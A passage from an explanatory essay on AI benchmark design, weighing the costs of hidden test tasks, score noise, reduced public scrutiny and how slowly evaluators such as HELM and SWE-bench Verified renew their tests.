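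One of those three tested clinical reasoning. In a simplified version of what happened, with invented numbers, the public description gives 65 per cent of the weight to knowledge and 35 per cent to reasoning. A model that scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning gets 57 overall. If the hidden questions really put 45 per cent on knowledge and 55 on reasoning, the score becomes 61. Customers still get the same model, so the score overstates its value by 4 points more.

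Dave and colleagues present such results as hypotheses, since they chose the weights and the definition of satisfaction themselves. When they kept the hidden weights equal to the public ones, no benchmark's gap widened or narrowed consistently. The simulation also doesn't test whether secrecy makes developers train more broadly. The researchers measured the source of the effect only in runs where fixed rules replaced the language models and the developers couldn't see which tests were hidden. In those runs, at least 93 per cent of the effect came from the changed scoring.

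Another approach tries to remove the advantage of preparing for a test without hiding the test. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model several developers who can spend resources on raising their scores on one benchmark. They study tune-before-test, a protocol in which the evaluator trains every model on the benchmark's kind of task before scoring it. A developer's earlier preparation then adds little, because its rivals receive the same training. They prove that under this protocol the game has only one equilibrium, in which the ranking follows the models' underlying quality. However, an evaluator would need companies' permission to train their models, and the protocol doesn't reward skills outside the benchmark.

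### What secrecy and renewal cost

#### Noisy scores

Revealing few tasks slows developers' learning but makes scores noisy. If tasks are pass-or-fail and a model solves about half of them, chance typically moves its score by about 18 points in a round of 8 tasks. If two models get separate sets of 8 tasks and one is truly 5 points better, the better model scores higher only about 48 per cent of the time, ties about 19 per cent and scores lower about 33 per cent. With 400 tasks each, it scores higher about 92 per cent of the time. Giving both models the same tasks cancels part of the noise.

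Truong and colleagues add the noise and the loss from developers' learning and derive the number of tasks that minimizes the sum. In their simulation, the formula gives about 10 tasks per round when ρ is 0.01 and about 12 when it is 0.1. The simulated sum was lowest at 3 and 34 tasks, respectively, though in the faster case a wide range of values did almost equally well. The formula is a rough guide for evaluators at best.

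An evaluator can also use more hidden tasks in each round, which reduces the noise without giving the developer more information. That works only if the developer can't record the questions. Most commercial models run on their developers' own servers, so an evaluator has to send every question there. The developer can log all of them, whereas a student who sits the SAT can remember and pass on only a few.

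#### Less public scrutiny

Hiding a test prevents outsiders from checking its questions for faults. OpenAI's reviewers found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro's public set, and any other group with enough engineers could have done the same. If the tasks had been hidden, people would have had to trust the evaluator to look for such faults and admit them.

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken* compares evaluators that keep their test data secret. The US standards agency, NIST, tests face recognition software on data that it often keeps secret even after the test has ended, and publishes detailed reports. Its secrecy is easier to accept because it is a government body that doesn't compete with the companies it tests. Scale AI runs its SEAL leaderboards on undisclosed questions and makes only their broad categories public. A private evaluator may sell other services to the companies it ranks, so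 outsiders have more reason to ask how it chose its questions.

An evaluator can publish each set of questions once it has stopped using them, so that outsiders can check past scores. But publishing them also teaches developers what the evaluator tends to ask. Giving independent auditors access to the questions still in use avoids that problem, as long as people trust the auditors.

#### Few new tasks

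Renewing a benchmark requires a supply of good new tasks. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model a benchmark that best distinguishes between AI models when its questions are about as hard as the strongest models can manage. As models improve, fewer and fewer experts can write replacements for the questions that have become too easy. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty, and they support this with pay data for more than a thousand professionals. The data come from micro1, a company that supplies such experts and therefore has an interest in their being scarce.

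Esposito and Zhang also argue that evaluators will spend too little, because most of the benefit of a good test goes to others. Suppose a year's worth of new tasks costs 3 million dollars and is worth 10 million in total to the buyers, researchers and regulators who use the scores. If the evaluator can recover only a fifth of that value, it gets 2 million and has no reason to produce the tasks. They recommend public funding, along with hidden live questions and published procedures.

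### How fast do evaluators renew their tests?

In Truong and colleagues' formula, the renewal rate needed, ρ, depends on how many tasks the evaluator reveals. To keep the long-run share at 0.1 with 400 possible tasks and 8 revealed per round, ρ has to be 0.18, which means moving nearly a fifth of the test's weight to neglected areas every round. With 64 revealed per round, no rate is high enough, because even replacing the whole selection every round leaves the share at 0.14.

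Few published figures exist to compare with this. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a large public collection of language model tests from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, or one every three months. Researchers produced hundreds of new benchmarks every year, so HELM's growth was limited by the work of adding them. If those 20 were the whole collection, a correction rate of a tenth per month would require two new benchmarks a month, six times HELM's rate.

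LiveBench, a benchmark that draws on recent material, gets new questions every month. This protects it against memorization but doesn't necessarily raise ρ, which measures how quickly the mix of skills tested moves towards what people need. Even if every question is new, ρ is zero when the questions always test the same skills. Chatbot Arena's mix of questions can follow its visitors' needs without anyone planning it, but many of a company's needs never appear there.

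SWE-bench Verified kept the same 500 tasks from its release until OpenAI withdrew it a year and a half later, so its ρ was zero. The time available for renewal has also shortened. *Dynatask* (2022) reports that models took several years to saturate older benchmarks such as ImageNet, and about a year to saturate language benchmarks from 2016 to 2019. On ARC-AGI-3, models got most of the way to saturation in eight months. An evaluator who needed a year to write, check and release a new version would have released it too late.

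These cases suggest that most evaluators renew their tests too slowly, but nobody has measured ρ for a real benchmark, and Truong and colleagues leave that to future work. Measuring it would require knowing which skills people need and how much weight each version of the test gave them. Those needs are measured less often than the weights are published.
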